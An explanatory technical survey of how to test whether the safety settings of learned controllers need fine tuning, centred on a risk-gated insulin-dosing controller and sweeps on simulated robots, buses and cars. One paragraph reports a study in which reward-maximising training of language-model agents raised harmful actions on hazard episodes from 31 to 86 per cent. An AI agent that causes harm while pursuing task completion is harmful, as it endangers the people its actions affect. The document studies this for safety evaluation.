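# Testing whether a learned controller's safety settings need fine tuning

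## Safety settings in learned controllers and what it means to depend on them

A learned controller is a computer program that chooses actions over and over, and whose rule for choosing came from data or from trial and error. Engineers don't write the rule, but they do fix a handful of numbers around it by hand: how much recent history the program takes into account, say, or how much predicted danger it tolerates. Numbers of this sort that affect how often the controller does harm are its safety settings, or safety hyperparameters. A controller needs fine tuning if it works only when someone has placed such a setting in a narrow range. (Machine-learning papers also use "fine-tuning" for further training of an existing network, which is a different thing.)

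In an insulin pump, for example, a sensor measures the wearer's glucose every few minutes and the program picks a dose. The reading is the observation, the dose is the action, and the policy is the rule for choosing a dose from what the program has received. Designers score each step with a reward, which is high while glucose stays in a healthy range, and a separate cost, which might be 1 for a dangerously low reading and 0 otherwise. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) give the usual definitions in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. The return is the sum of rewards over one run, or episode, and the episode cost is the sum of costs. The controller should make the expected return as large as possible while keeping the expected episode cost at or below a budget. "Expected" means averaged over episodes, so a budget of 25 permits a cost of 25 in every episode,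 but also nine episodes with a cost of 0 followed by one with a cost of 250.

A glucose reading alone isn't enough to determine the right insulin dose. A wearer at a given glucose level may have eaten ten minutes ago, or may have taken insulin that has yet to act, and the two cases call for opposite decisions. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) include unobserved meals and delayed insulin among the hidden quantities in this problem. Partial observability means that the current observation leaves out something that matters. The textbook remedy is to plan with a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state given everything that has happened so far. This takes a lot of computation and needs a good model of the world. A less demanding remedy is to give the controller a stretch of recent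 observations and actions and let it learn how to use them. Robots can face the same problem. In two of the navigation tasks that Kwon and colleagues use, the agent's distance sensor is broken, so the agent detects a hazard only by touching it and must rely on memory to avoid driving into it again.

### What the settings do, and when

| Setting | What it fixes | When it acts | Changing it on a finished controller |
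|---|---|---|---|
| History length | How many past observations and actions the controller takes into account | Training and decisions | Usually means retraining |
| Risk threshold | The predicted risk above which the controller refuses an action | Decisions, sometimes training too | One number to edit |
| Ensemble size | How many separately trained models the controller compares | Training and decisions | Extra models need training |
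| Cost limit | The largest average cost allowed | Usually training | Retraining, unless the limit is an input |
| Lagrange multiplier | The weight on cost when return and cost form one objective | Usually training | Retraining, with exceptions |

For each candidate dose, the controller of Liu and colleagues predicts the risk of a violation in the near future. It drops every dose whose risk exceeds a threshold and takes the most valuable of the rest. If no dose passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The threshold is easy to edit after training, but the published algorithm also applies this filter during training, so the threshold affects which doses the controller tries while learning. Retraining at each threshold may therefore give different results from editing it afterwards, and it matters which method a paper describes.

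Ensemble size is the number of critics, which are networks that estimate the return to expect after an action. Liu and colleagues train several critics and keep the highest and lowest estimates for each dose, Q⁺ and Q⁻. With predicted risk ρ, the dose gets the value (1 − ρ)Q⁺ + ρQ⁻. If the estimates for a dose range from 6 to 10, its value is 9.6 at a risk of 0.1 and 6.8 at a risk of 0.8. Disagreement among the critics therefore counts against a dose mainly when its predicted risk is high. Adding a critic can widen the range between the highest and lowest estimates but cannot narrow it.

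A cost limit normally applies during training, when the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose average cost stays within the limit. The Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ, enforces the limit. Training maximises return minus λ times the excess of cost over the limit, and most algorithms adjust λ during training, raising it when cost is too high. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best λ is exactly zero while average cost is under the limit and jumps to its maximum as soon as cost goes over. The gradual updates used in practice can oscillate because λ and the policy change in response to each other. So even when the algorithm adjusts λ automatically, someone still has to set its step size or upper bound.

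Both the cost budget and λ can be adjusted while the controller is in use. Kwon and colleagues give their network the remaining budget as an input at every step, so an operator can set a new budget without retraining. They also update λ after each test episode, in proportion to how far the episode exceeded the budget, and use it to make actions with high predicted cost less likely. Neither adjustment changes the network's weights. In all five of their environments, average cost was lower with the λ updates than for the same kind of model without them, but the final return fell in four. For a given history, a larger λ can't raise the predicted cost of the next action, but it guarantees nothing about the cost of the whole episode.

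### Approximation settings and preference settings

A history of eight readings is a stand-in for the whole history, which a designer with unlimited data and computing power would use. The history length and the number of critics are therefore approximation settings. A risk threshold or a cost limit is a preference setting. It represents how much harm someone will accept in exchange for performance, so it ought to change what the controller does. The distinction and both names are this reference's own; papers tend to list all such numbers together as hyperparameters.

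History length and the risk threshold should be considered separately because the same experimental result can be good for one and bad for the other. If safety stays level while the history length doubles, the designer has one less setting to worry about. But if it stays level while the risk threshold goes from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold may have no effect, perhaps because predicted risks never fall in that range or because a separate safeguard blocks the dangerous doses first. An operator who later lowers the threshold to protect a frail patient would then get no protection from it.

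*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example of a preference setting, the permitted probability that an episode's cost exceeds a given level. The experiment trained controllers at a range of permitted probabilities, with 500 repeats. Measured violation rates settled at between a quarter and a half of the permitted probability, so the setting is overcautious, but changing it does change the violation rate. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), likewise, different values of a "safety bias" produce trade-offs between reward and cost that fall roughly on a straight line.

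Some settings are hard to classify. A Lagrange multiplier that a designer fixes by hand expresses a preference, though in units few people could interpret, while one that an algorithm adjusts is a means of meeting a cost limit. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides an awkward case. Its method learns from recorded behaviour and has a setting for how well the records must support a state before the method retains it. This setting seems to concern only approximation, but raising it from 0.005 to 0.2 on a drone-flying task cut cost substantially and lost some reward, as raising a caution setting would. At 0.3, cost rose again and reward fell further. It seems best to classify a setting by its purpose and treat unexpected effects like these as findings about the controller.

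### Reading a sensitivity curve

A sensitivity curve plots performance or safety against the value of one setting while all the others stay fixed; *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) uses the term this way. The experiment that produces the curve is called a one-at-a-time sweep. Each point should average several training runs with different seeds (the starting number of the random generator), because learning turns out differently each time. Testing ten values with 30 seeds each takes 300 training runs. A setting that acts only at decision time needs just 30, because the same trained controllers can be tested at all ten values.

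A plateau is a stretch of the curve where the outcome hardly changes, and a cliff is a place where a small change in the setting changes the outcome a lot. The default is the value designers use unless they have a reason to pick another. It deserves less trust than it usually gets because, as Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, the defaults in released code probably come from tuning on a small set of simulations.

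Patterson and colleagues also explain how curves can be misread. If the best value lies at the end of the tested range, the range was too narrow and a better value may lie outside it. A sharp spike may come from testing too few values rather than from the algorithm itself. Missing a real jump between tested values is a worse error for safety. Suppose the tested risk thresholds are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and dangerous lows jump at 0.3. The plot will show a gentle slope from 0.25 to 0.5, and a default of 0.25 will seem to have a wider safety margin than it does. This is partly why Patterson and colleagues call insensitivity hard to show convincingly, since it takes a wide range, many values in between, and possibly several environments.

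The height of a sensitivity curve, which shows how well the controller performs, matters as well as its shape. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* (2019) describes thousands of runs of six algorithms on a simulated moon landing, with randomly drawn settings, and measures sensitivity by how much the total reward changed between configurations. The least sensitive algorithm was a version of DQN, a standard method that learns the value of each action, but the DQN family appeared robust because it did equally badly across configurations. A curve drawn from performance at the end of training may also be mostly noise, because some configurations collapse midway through learning or near its end, as *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

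People who say that a controller "isn't sensitive" to a setting may be answering any of three questions.

- Does the setting matter? This concerns the whole range of values that someone might plausibly choose, and the gap between the best and worst outcomes in it.
- Is the default near a cliff? This concerns the neighbourhood of one value, and above all the side on which harm increases.
- Must the value change for each new task? No number of points on a single task's curve can settle this.

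A risk threshold may matter enormously and still need no fine tuning, if performance changes little across a wide range of values around the default. Liu and colleagues report that their glucose controller works well at its defaults without fine tuning. That claim is mostly about whether small changes to the settings would make performance drop sharply.

On the question about new tasks, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports an experiment that imposed a single cost limit of 20 on six simulated robot tasks. Returns held up in running and in one navigation task, but fell to near zero for all four methods in two other tasks, Push and Button. The paper takes this as support for the usual practice of scaling the limit to each task's difficulty, so that comparisons between algorithms remain informative. That is fair for a benchmark, but a limit chosen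 for that purpose doesn't express how much harm anyone finds acceptable, and a hospital or a factory couldn't loosen its limit simply because the task was hard.

### Why safety needs its own curve

Most sensitivity curves in reinforcement learning show average return, which can stay level while safety violations multiply. *Saute RL* (2022) compares six training methods on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals past hazards. Average return ranged from 2.72 to 2.96, a difference well within the spread for any one method, while average safety cost ranged from 0.22 to 19.88. Although these are six methods rather than six values of one setting, a curve of their returns would look flat. In *Monotone Viability Learning*, removing a step that calibrates predicted probabilities left average reward over eight tasks about the same but raised the safety cost.

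König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, took six policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart, all with nearly the maximum average return, and tried to prove mathematically that each would stay safe for 200 steps. None could be proved safe for all 200, and one could be proved safe for only 27. A policy can be safe even when the proof fails, but the researchers found actual failures in two of the six. One of those two failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions. A test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly a one in 8,000 chance of catching such a failure, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 25 million episodes. Reward in this task stops when the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so the average return hid these failures even though the return included the entire safety requirement.

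Return and harm can also rise together. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, trained language-model agents to carry out harmless requests in settings where a hidden hazard occasionally makes the direct route destructive. Training with a standard method that maximises average reward raised one model's completion rate on ordinary episodes of one benchmark from 65 to 86 per cent, but it also raised the rate of harm on episodes with a hazard from 31 to 86 per cent. Tuning a setting by completion rate alone would have selected the more harmful agent.

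Average cost is better to plot, but it has a milder form of the same weakness. One method in the *Saute RL* comparison had an average cost of about 1 and no cost in at least 90 per cent of episodes, yet the cost was 39 or more in the worst 1 per cent. *SB-TRPO* reports the safety probability, which is the share of episodes with no violation. With this measure, many clean episodes can't dilute a bad one, but slight and grave violations count the same, so a tail figure is still worth including.

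A safety curve isn't enough on its own either, because the simplest way to avoid harm is to do nothing. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compares two ways of training a driver in a simulator. On the hardest roads, the new method reduced the catastrophe rate from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. But 28.6 per cent of its episodes combined zero cost with very little return, compared with 5.2 per cent for the older method, so passive driving may account for part of the gain. Most of the new method's passive episodes came from two of the ten training runs. The "safe reward" in *SB-TRPO* helps expose this problem. It averages return over all episodes, counting the return as zero in any episode with a violation, so a parked car earns almost no safe reward even though its safety probability is perfect.

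## A glucose controller whose authors report no need for fine tuning

Liu and colleagues base their claim that their insulin controller needs no fine tuning on simulated-patient sweeps that varied one setting at a time. The sweeps support the claim fairly well for the history length and the number of critics, but not for the risk threshold. Even the flat curves have several possible explanations, some of which would make the result much less general than it looks.

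### One decision, step by step

Every three minutes the controller receives a glucose reading and chooses a bolus, a single dose of insulin, from a fixed list of sizes. Before choosing, it summarizes the last W steps of readings and doses, where W is 8 (24 minutes) by default. The summary includes the current reading, its trend, the previous dose and the insulin on board, an estimate of how much earlier insulin is still active.

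From this summary, the controller predicts a risk for each dose. It drops the doses whose risk is over the threshold, R_max, and gives the one with the best risk-weighted mix of the critics' highest and lowest estimates. If every dose is over the threshold, it gives the least risky one without using the critics' estimates. By default, R_max is 0.25 and the number of critics, M, is five.

Suppose the choices are 0, 1 and 2 units, with predicted risks of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. The critics' estimates range from 4 to 5 for no insulin, from 3 to 8 for one unit and from 7 to 9 for two. The mixed values are 4.95, 7.0 and 8.2, but the risk of two units is over the threshold, so the controller gives one. With a threshold of 0.5 it would give two units, and with a threshold of 0.1 it would give none. Adding a sixth critic would change the choice only if its estimates differed sharply from those of the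 other five, for instance if it valued no insulin above 7. The threshold directly limits which doses the controller can give, and the number of critics matters only if it changes the order of the doses that pass.

Some parts of the system lie outside this rule. Hard-coded shields withhold insulin when glucose is clearly too low or falling. Training begins with a warm-up period in which a rule-based "teacher" picks the doses, which avoids dangerous experiments. The records of those doses stay in the training data. At each step, the reward the critics learn from is reduced by a risk penalty, which is the predicted risk of the chosen dose times a fixed weight.

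### Results on simulated patients

Liu and colleagues tested the controller in the UVa/Padova simulator, a mathematical model of glucose and insulin in virtual patients that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for some preclinical testing. Each patient had 30 days of training and then 14 days of evaluation, with four meals a day at roughly fixed times. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

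The table compares the risk-gated controller with three of its six rivals. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard learning method with no separate limit on cost. PID is a classical feedback rule with no learning, and the belief planner is the computationally demanding textbook approach the new controller is meant to replace. The figures are percentages of time, with standard deviations.

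| Patients and controller | 70–180 mg/dL | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: risk-gated | 82.0 ± 12.0 | 4.2 ± 7.2 | 13.8 ± 10.6 |
| Adults: PPO | 77.3 ± 16.9 | 2.2 ± 4.5 | 20.5 ± 17.2 |
| Adults: PID | 80.4 ± 18.8 | 9.7 ± 13.3 | 10.0 ± 7.2 |
| Adults: belief planner | 74.4 ± 16.5 | 11.6 ± 12.2 | 14.0 ± 8.1 |
| Adolescents: risk-gated | 71.6 ± 16.5 | 11.2 ± 11.1 | 17.2 ± 14.8 |
| Adolescents: PPO | 65.7 ± 17.1 | 13.8 ± 14.4 | 20.5 ± 18.8 |
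| Adolescents: PID | 66.6 ± 21.0 | 20.3 ± 15.4 | 13.1 ± 10.7 |
| Adolescents: belief planner | 56.9 ± 8.6 | 10.0 ± 8.0 | 33.1 ± 7.7 |

The new controller had the highest average time in range in both age groups and ran about ten times faster than the belief planner, but it did less well on low glucose. Adults spent 4.2 per cent of the time below 70, about an hour a day, compared with half an hour with PPO. The controller ranked fourth of seven on this measure. Clinical guidelines recommend keeping time below 70 under 4 per cent. The adult average narrowly misses that goal, and the adolescent average is nearly three times the limit.

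The results also vary a lot around the averages. The standard deviation for adults' time below 70 is larger than the mean. If it describes the spread across the ten virtual patients, at least one of them must have spent more than 15 per cent of the time below 70, which is over three and a half hours a day.

Liu and colleagues average each controller's rank on the three measures, and theirs comes first in both groups. This average gives time above 180 the same weight as time below 70, although low glucose is the more acute danger. Someone who cared mostly about avoiding lows in adults would choose PPO or one of the two other learned controllers that did slightly better than PPO. So Liu and colleagues are partly judging how to weigh lows against highs when they say the default threshold gives a "favorable balance".

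They also tried the method on two simulated navigation tasks. It cut average cost from PPO's 109.9 to 36.9 on one task and from 278.5 to 106.5 on the other, but earned a little under half of PPO's reward. Both costs are still above 25, the usual limit on these tasks.

### What the sweeps found

Liu and colleagues varied the history length, the risk threshold and the number of critics one at a time, with three seeds for each value, and plotted time in range and time below 70. They describe results as stable at history lengths close to 24 minutes. Adding critics beyond a small number made no substantial difference, and time below 70 stayed low at every ensemble size they tested. By contrast, lower risk thresholds made the controller more conservative, and higher ones could substantially increase time below 70.

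A further sweep varied the weight of the risk penalty from 0 to 1. The outcomes were reward and cost, which Liu and colleagues use for navigation, so this sweep probably didn't involve glucose. With no penalty, reward was moderate and cost was fairly high. Weights between 0.05 and 0.20 gave good combinations of the two, and a weight of 0.85 put more emphasis on reducing cost. Reward and cost did not change monotonically as the weight increased.

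Liu and colleagues attribute this to the risk filter, which keeps working whatever the penalty is. Their decision rule makes this plausible. With a threshold of 0.25, whenever any action passes the filter, the chosen action has a predicted risk of at most 0.25, so the penalty is at most a quarter of its weight. They still call the penalty a "conservatism knob", which seems generous. A safety knob is useful only if turning it up reliably makes the controller safer, and an operator who raised this one a little couldn't count on that.

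### How far the claim holds

Liu and colleagues state their conclusion in two different ways. They first write that the controller doesn't rely on a finely tuned history length or ensemble size, which is a reasonable reading of two flat curves. A few sentences later, they include the threshold among the defaults that need no fine tuning, even though they have just explained that larger thresholds can substantially increase hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose).

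Read charitably, the broader version could mean that nobody needs to hit 0.25 exactly. If the threshold changes the controller's behaviour gradually, a hospital that chose 0.22 or 0.28 would get slightly more or slightly less caution. But this depends on how far above 0.25 time below 70 starts to climb. The default has a comfortable margin if the climb starts at 0.45, but if it starts at 0.27, even a small increase in the threshold could cause harm. Liu and colleagues describe the direction of the effect but not where the climb starts.

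Someone could measure the distance with little work by testing the controllers already trained at 0.25 at every threshold from 0.20 to 0.40 in steps of 0.01. In a second experiment, they would have to retrain controllers at a few of those thresholds to cover the case where a designer picks a different value from the start.

Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that they calibrated the threshold and the risk penalty by hand. This weakens the evidence from the default value of 0.25. If they chose it after looking at results on the same virtual patients, it was bound to look well placed on those patients. A designer with a different patient group or a different way of scoring risk would also have to repeat the calibration. Hand calibration is still consistent with the claim about fine tuning, since a person can pick a value by hand from a wide range of acceptable ones.

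### Why 98 per cent agreement doesn't validate the threshold

Liu and colleagues also compared the risk that the controller predicted at each step with a risk they computed afterwards from the patient's actual glucose levels. The two were on the same side of the 0.25 threshold in 98.12 per cent of steps, which might seem to show that 0.25 is the right threshold.

This is good evidence that the controller predicts its own risk score accurately, but almost no evidence about the threshold, because the predicted and realised risks come from the same formula. The controller applies the formula to the glucose response it predicts, and the check applies it to the actual response. Suppose the formula gave far too low a score to a patient whose glucose was falling fast. The predicted and realised risks would both be too low and would agree almost perfectly, but the patient would still end up with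 low glucose. Liu and colleagues themselves describe the comparison as a test against the controller's own risk target, not against an independent clinical label.

The comparison also covers only the next reading, three minutes ahead. Glucose rarely changes much in that time, but a dose of insulin acts for hours, so forecasts can be very accurate for the next reading and still be poor for the dose's effect hours later.

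The risk seems more likely to be a graded score of how bad the glucose response is than a probability. If the realised risk were 1 for a low reading and 0 otherwise, a forecast of 0.25 would be wrong by at least 0.25 every time, but the average error was 0.0055. A doctor couldn't set the threshold by deciding what probability of harm is acceptable, because the risk isn't on that scale.

Predicted risk was above the threshold in 47.60 per cent of steps and realised risk in 49.27 per cent. Together with the 98.12 per cent agreement, these figures imply that in about 1.8 per cent of steps the controller predicted an acceptable risk but the realised risk was over the threshold, while the opposite mistake happened in only about 0.1 per cent. The errors were rare, but nearly all of them were on the dangerous side. The percentages also match 457, 473 and 942 steps out of 960, the number of three-minute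 steps in the 48 hours that the paper plots, so they probably describe two days of data from one simulated patient.

A real test of 0.25 needs an outcome that the risk formula did not help produce. One candidate is the time glucose spends below 70 in the few hours after doses at each level of predicted risk. Another is the Risk Index, a clinical measure. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses it because it is independent of the reward and cost in training. The index depends only on glucose and rises steeply towards the extremes. A reading of 70 or 180 scores about 8, and a reading of 54 scores about 18.

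### What else could make the curves flat

The flat curves for history length and ensemble size may mean that the controller works about equally well across a range of values. But a curve can also be flat because of masking, where another safeguard prevents the harm that a bad value would otherwise cause. In that case, the setting would matter if the safeguard were removed.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example of a shield having this much influence. The experiment trained agents to cross a grid with pools of lava, using a shield that blocked any move whose computed risk was over a threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001. The agents had few violations with either threshold, despite the tenfold difference. An agent without a shield still reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. Changes to many of the agent's other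 settings might also look harmless under such a shield.

The hard-coded shields are the most obvious possible reason that the glucose controller seems not to need fine tuning. A controller with too short a history might recommend insulin at the wrong moment, but the shields would withhold it whenever glucose was already low or falling. Time with glucose below 70 would then stay about the same at every history length.

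The shields may not explain everything, however. Raising the risk threshold increased time below 70, which wouldn't have happened if the shields prevented nearly all the lows. Some lows probably get past them because insulin acts with a delay. A dose can be too large while glucose is still normal, and by the time a shield reacts to the fall, the insulin is already in the body. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes an earlier controller by three of the same authors, with similar protection. It limited insulin according to glucose and its trend, capped the insulin on board and added a separate cap late at night. Its three virtual adults still spent between 1.7 and 9.1 per cent of the time below 70.

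Shields don't always reduce the differences between controllers either. Kwon, Lamp and Feng tested eight learning algorithms on virtual patients not used in training, with and without a shield that forecasts glucose and makes dangerous doses less likely. One algorithm did very badly in both conditions. Among the other seven, average time in range for type 1 diabetes ran from about 74 to 81 per cent without the shield and from 73 to 86 per cent with it. The differences grew because the shield helped some algorithms much more than others. A shield that forbids dangerous doses outright could behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to test whether a shield masks differences between controllers instead of assuming that it does.

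A different explanation applies only to the history length. The controller does well with only twenty-four minutes of history, even though insulin acts for hours, perhaps because one of its inputs is the insulin on board. Kwon, Lamp and Feng calculate this quantity by adding up all earlier boluses, each reduced according to its age. If Liu and colleagues calculate theirs in a similar way, it includes information from long before the window begins. For example, if the active insulin halves every hour, a patient who received four units two hours ago has one unit on board, and the controller gets that figure whether its window is six minutes long or sixty. The current reading would also be the same, and the trend needs only the last few readings, so changing the history length may hardly change the information the controller receives.

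That would still be useful to a designer building the same controller, who would have one less number to worry about. But it would be a mistake to conclude that 24 minutes of history is enough to control glucose, and so to give another controller a 24-minute window with no insulin-on-board figure.

Predicted risk was over the threshold in 47.6 per cent of steps, which is a reason to doubt the finding on the number of critics. Liu and colleagues don't specify which dose this risk belongs to. It is probably the dose the patient received, because no other dose has an actual glucose response to compare with the prediction. If so, the controller used its fallback nearly half the time, since it gives a dose over the threshold only when every dose is over it. The critics have no role in the fallback or when only one dose passes. The ensemble could therefore have been unused for most of the two days,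 and its size would then have made little difference however badly the critics performed. If the figure instead refers to a dose the controller considered before filtering, it can't be used to tell how often the critics were in use.

The critics may also agree closely because they all learn from the same records, in which case the highest and lowest of five estimates would be about the same as the highest and lowest of three. And if the teacher's doses make up much of the training data, controllers with different settings may end up similar because they learned from nearly the same examples.

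All of these are hypotheses, and each suggests an experiment.

| Hypothesis | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The shields prevent the lows | Repeat the history-length and ensemble-size sweeps with the shields off | Time below 70 begins to vary with the setting |
| Insulin on board carries older history | Count only doses inside the window, then repeat the history-length sweep | Short windows do clearly worse |
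| The fallback leaves the critics idle | Log each use of the fallback, and repeat the ensemble-size sweep at a higher threshold | The fallback is frequent, and ensemble size matters more when it is rarer |
| The critics nearly agree | Record the gap between the highest and lowest estimates for each dose | The gap is too small to change the order of the doses |
| The teacher's records dominate | Discard them after the warm-up and repeat both sweeps | Results differ more between settings |

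None of this needs much computing power. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and report a runtime of 144 seconds for adults. If that is the time for one patient, a sweep of five history lengths, three seeds and ten patients, with and without shields, would take about 12 hours.

The shields could be turned off only for the test or during training as well, and it's worth doing both. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two similar experiments on a simulated drone flying a loop. The drone's controller has a final layer that corrects each action so that the drone can stay within safe limits. When the researchers removed the layer from a controller trained with it, the controller had not learned to stay within the limits by itself. When they trained a controller without the layer and added it only for the test, the drone was safe but followed its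 path much less accurately. In the glucose case, removing the shields only for the test would measure how much the trained controller depends on them. Removing them from training as well would show whether the learned parts can do the shields' job, and whether the history length matters more when they have to.

Anyone running these experiments should also check whether the simulator has its own hidden safety rules. The virtual patient in Kwon, Lamp and Feng's simulator rejects any bolus when glucose is below 70, any second bolus within an hour, and any bolus beyond eight a day. These rules apply even in the runs without a shield.

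The shields come with this controller, so its patients benefit from the flat curve whatever the cause. But the result wouldn't carry over to a pump with different shields, or to a day when the shields stay inactive because a faulty sensor reads 110 while the patient is at 60. A designer who believed that a good choice of history length and a hard stop were independent protections might have only one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that a policy trained with no information about its safety filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. Time below 70 wouldn't reveal these attempts as long as the filter kept working, but a count of how often the shields withheld insulin at each history length would, and it could go on the same plot.

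## Sweeps of one setting at a time in other controllers

In the glucose sweeps, the number of critics hardly mattered and the risk threshold mattered a lot. Researchers have run similar sweeps on simulated robots, buses and cars. The results are mostly similar, but several come from very few training runs, and in some sweeps the researchers didn't measure harm.

*Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) varies five settings of a controller on two running robots, and varies its ensemble size again on a bus line. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varies two settings of a controller that drives a car through junctions without traffic lights. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that must avoid catastrophic failures while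 still learning. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a racing car a danger signal from a model that compares camera images with written descriptions.

| Setting | Source | Values | Seeds | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble size | Zhang and colleagues | 2, 5, 10, 20 | 5 | Two running robots | Training broke down at 2; level from 5 on one robot, very noisy on the other |
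| Ensemble size | Zhang and colleagues | 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 | 3 | Bus line | 10 and 20 did best in training |
| Ensemble size | Li and colleagues | 3 to 10 | Not stated | Driving at junctions | Better up to 5, no consistent gain after that |
| Tail-risk level | Li and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.0 | Not stated | Driving at junctions | 0.25 was the best compromise |
| Overestimation coefficient | Bharadhwaj and colleagues | 0.05, 0.5, 5 | Not stated | Not stated | "Nearly same performance" |
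| Permitted failure probability | Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Several, down to 0 | 4 | Navigation and robot tasks | Stricter values meant fewer failures and slower learning |
| Danger threshold | Tetteh and Fleming | Around 0.5 | 1 | Racing past barricades | Default of 0.5 kept, on pilot evidence |

### Ensemble size

The RE-SAC sweep uses two robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, which earn reward by running. The table below gives the average return and standard deviation over five seeds. Zhang and colleagues don't report the last column, which is inferred from their averages and standard deviations.

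| Critics | HalfCheetah | Ant | Ant runs that probably learned to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Training broke down | Training broke down | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 16,356 ± 3,995 | 2,621 ± 5,262 | 1 of 5 |
| 10 | 16,171 ± 4,436 | 6,829 ± 8,586 | 2 of 5 |
| 20 | 16,487 ± 2,803 | 7,012 ± 8,920 | 2 of 5 |

With two critics, the calculations in the robot version of RE-SAC stopped producing valid numbers. Two critics aren't too few in general, since soft actor-critic, a standard method that uses two, earned about 12,000 on Ant in the same paper, and RE-SAC itself trained with two on the bus line. Something else in the robot version must make two critics unstable. Zhang and colleagues didn't try three or four critics on the robots, so the smallest number that works could be three, four or five, and there is no evidence that going from five to four to save computing time would be safe.

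On HalfCheetah, the average returns with five or more critics are within 2 per cent of each other, which looks like a plateau, though an uncertain one. Returns vary so much between runs that the true averages for 5 and 20 critics could differ by about 5,000, nearly a third of the return, and five seeds might not be enough to detect it.

The Ant results are harder to interpret because the standard deviation is larger than the average at every ensemble size that trained. If one run out of five earned about 13,000 and the others earned nothing, the average would be about 2,600 and the standard deviation about 5,200, almost exactly the result for five critics. The results for 10 and 20 critics are consistent with two successful runs out of five. Zhang and colleagues report this pattern at several settings, where some seeds earned over 20,000 on Ant while others earned close to zero.

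The apparent improvement from 5 critics to 10 is probably due to one more training run in which the controller learned to run. If the true success rates were 20 and 40 per cent, an experimenter would need about 80 training runs with each number of critics for a good chance of detecting the difference. The average return of 2,621 isn't much use to an engineer here, because none of the five runs had a return close to it. The share of runs that succeeded would be more informative.

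The bus controller decides how long each bus waits at a stop, to keep buses from bunching together. Its reward is negative, and closer to zero is better. Over the last 100 training episodes, ensembles of 10 and 20 critics scored about −435,000 and −434,000, compared with −592,000 for 2, −569,000 for 5 and −458,000 for 40. Small ensembles look worse in training, and less reliable from seed to seed. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the finished controllers from two of the three seeds, the ensemble of two scored −443,000, between the ensembles of 10 and 20. The ensemble of five was still far behind at −557,000. It seems unlikely that five critics are really worse than both two and ten. With only two seeds, the result is more likely to be bad luck.

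A one-line rule with no learning, which holds a bus when it is closer to the bus ahead than to the bus behind, scored −437,000 in a single test run. This was slightly better than the test score of any learned controller. If there is a plateau between 10 and 20 critics, its scores are about the same as this rule's.

Only one of the three ensemble-size sweeps, the one for the driving controller, measured safety directly. Li and colleagues report that increasing the number of critics from three to five raised the success rate and reduced violations, which include collisions and breaches of traffic rules. Increasing it to seven or ten brought no consistent further gain, and some measures got worse. They chose five, partly because computing time grows almost in proportion to the number of critics.

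Computing time is a weaker reason to stop at five critics than it sounds, at least for running the finished controller. A decision takes 21.9 milliseconds on average with five critics, including about 9 for the critics themselves. Ten critics would bring the total to roughly 31 milliseconds, while a controller that acts ten times a second has 100 for each decision. These timings come from a powerful desktop graphics card, and a car's computer may be slower. Still, the extra time would have been worth it if ten critics had been clearly safer. The better reason to stop at five is that Li and colleagues saw no reliable benefit from using more.

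### Why the choice of tasks can decide the verdict

Another RE-SAC sweep, of the independence ratio, had opposite results on the two robots. Each critic learns by adjusting its estimate towards a target that includes a prediction of later reward. The independence ratio sets how much of this prediction is the critic's own and how much is the lowest prediction in the ensemble. At 0 every critic uses the lowest prediction, and at 1 each critic uses only its own.

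| Independence ratio | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,199 ± 4,128 | 14,045 ± 3,087 |
| 0.25 | 8,170 ± 1,977 | 8,929 ± 6,971 |
| 0.5 | 12,311 ± 3,250 | 5,375 ± 6,876 |
| 0.75 | 13,157 ± 2,978 | 4,564 ± 9,154 |
| 1 | 16,609 ± 5,711 | −11 ± 8 |

As the ratio goes up, return rises steadily on HalfCheetah and falls steadily on Ant. A team that had tested only HalfCheetah would have chosen a ratio of 1, at which Ant failed in all five runs. Noise isn't a serious objection here because the differences between the two ends of the range are so large.

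This setting needs a different value for each task, at least with the other settings Zhang and colleagues used. Averaging over both robots would hide this, because the combined average is between about 8,300 and 9,200 at every ratio. A reader could easily conclude from it that the ratio doesn't matter.

A task can also be too easy to show whether a safety setting matters. Tetteh and Fleming trained racing cars on three tracks with a cost for every step in contact with an obstacle. PPO with no safety mechanism had an average cost of zero on the open track, 217 with cones, and 269 with barricades in the racing line. A sweep of any safety setting on the open track would probably produce a flat cost curve, which would not show whether the setting matters on a track with obstacles.

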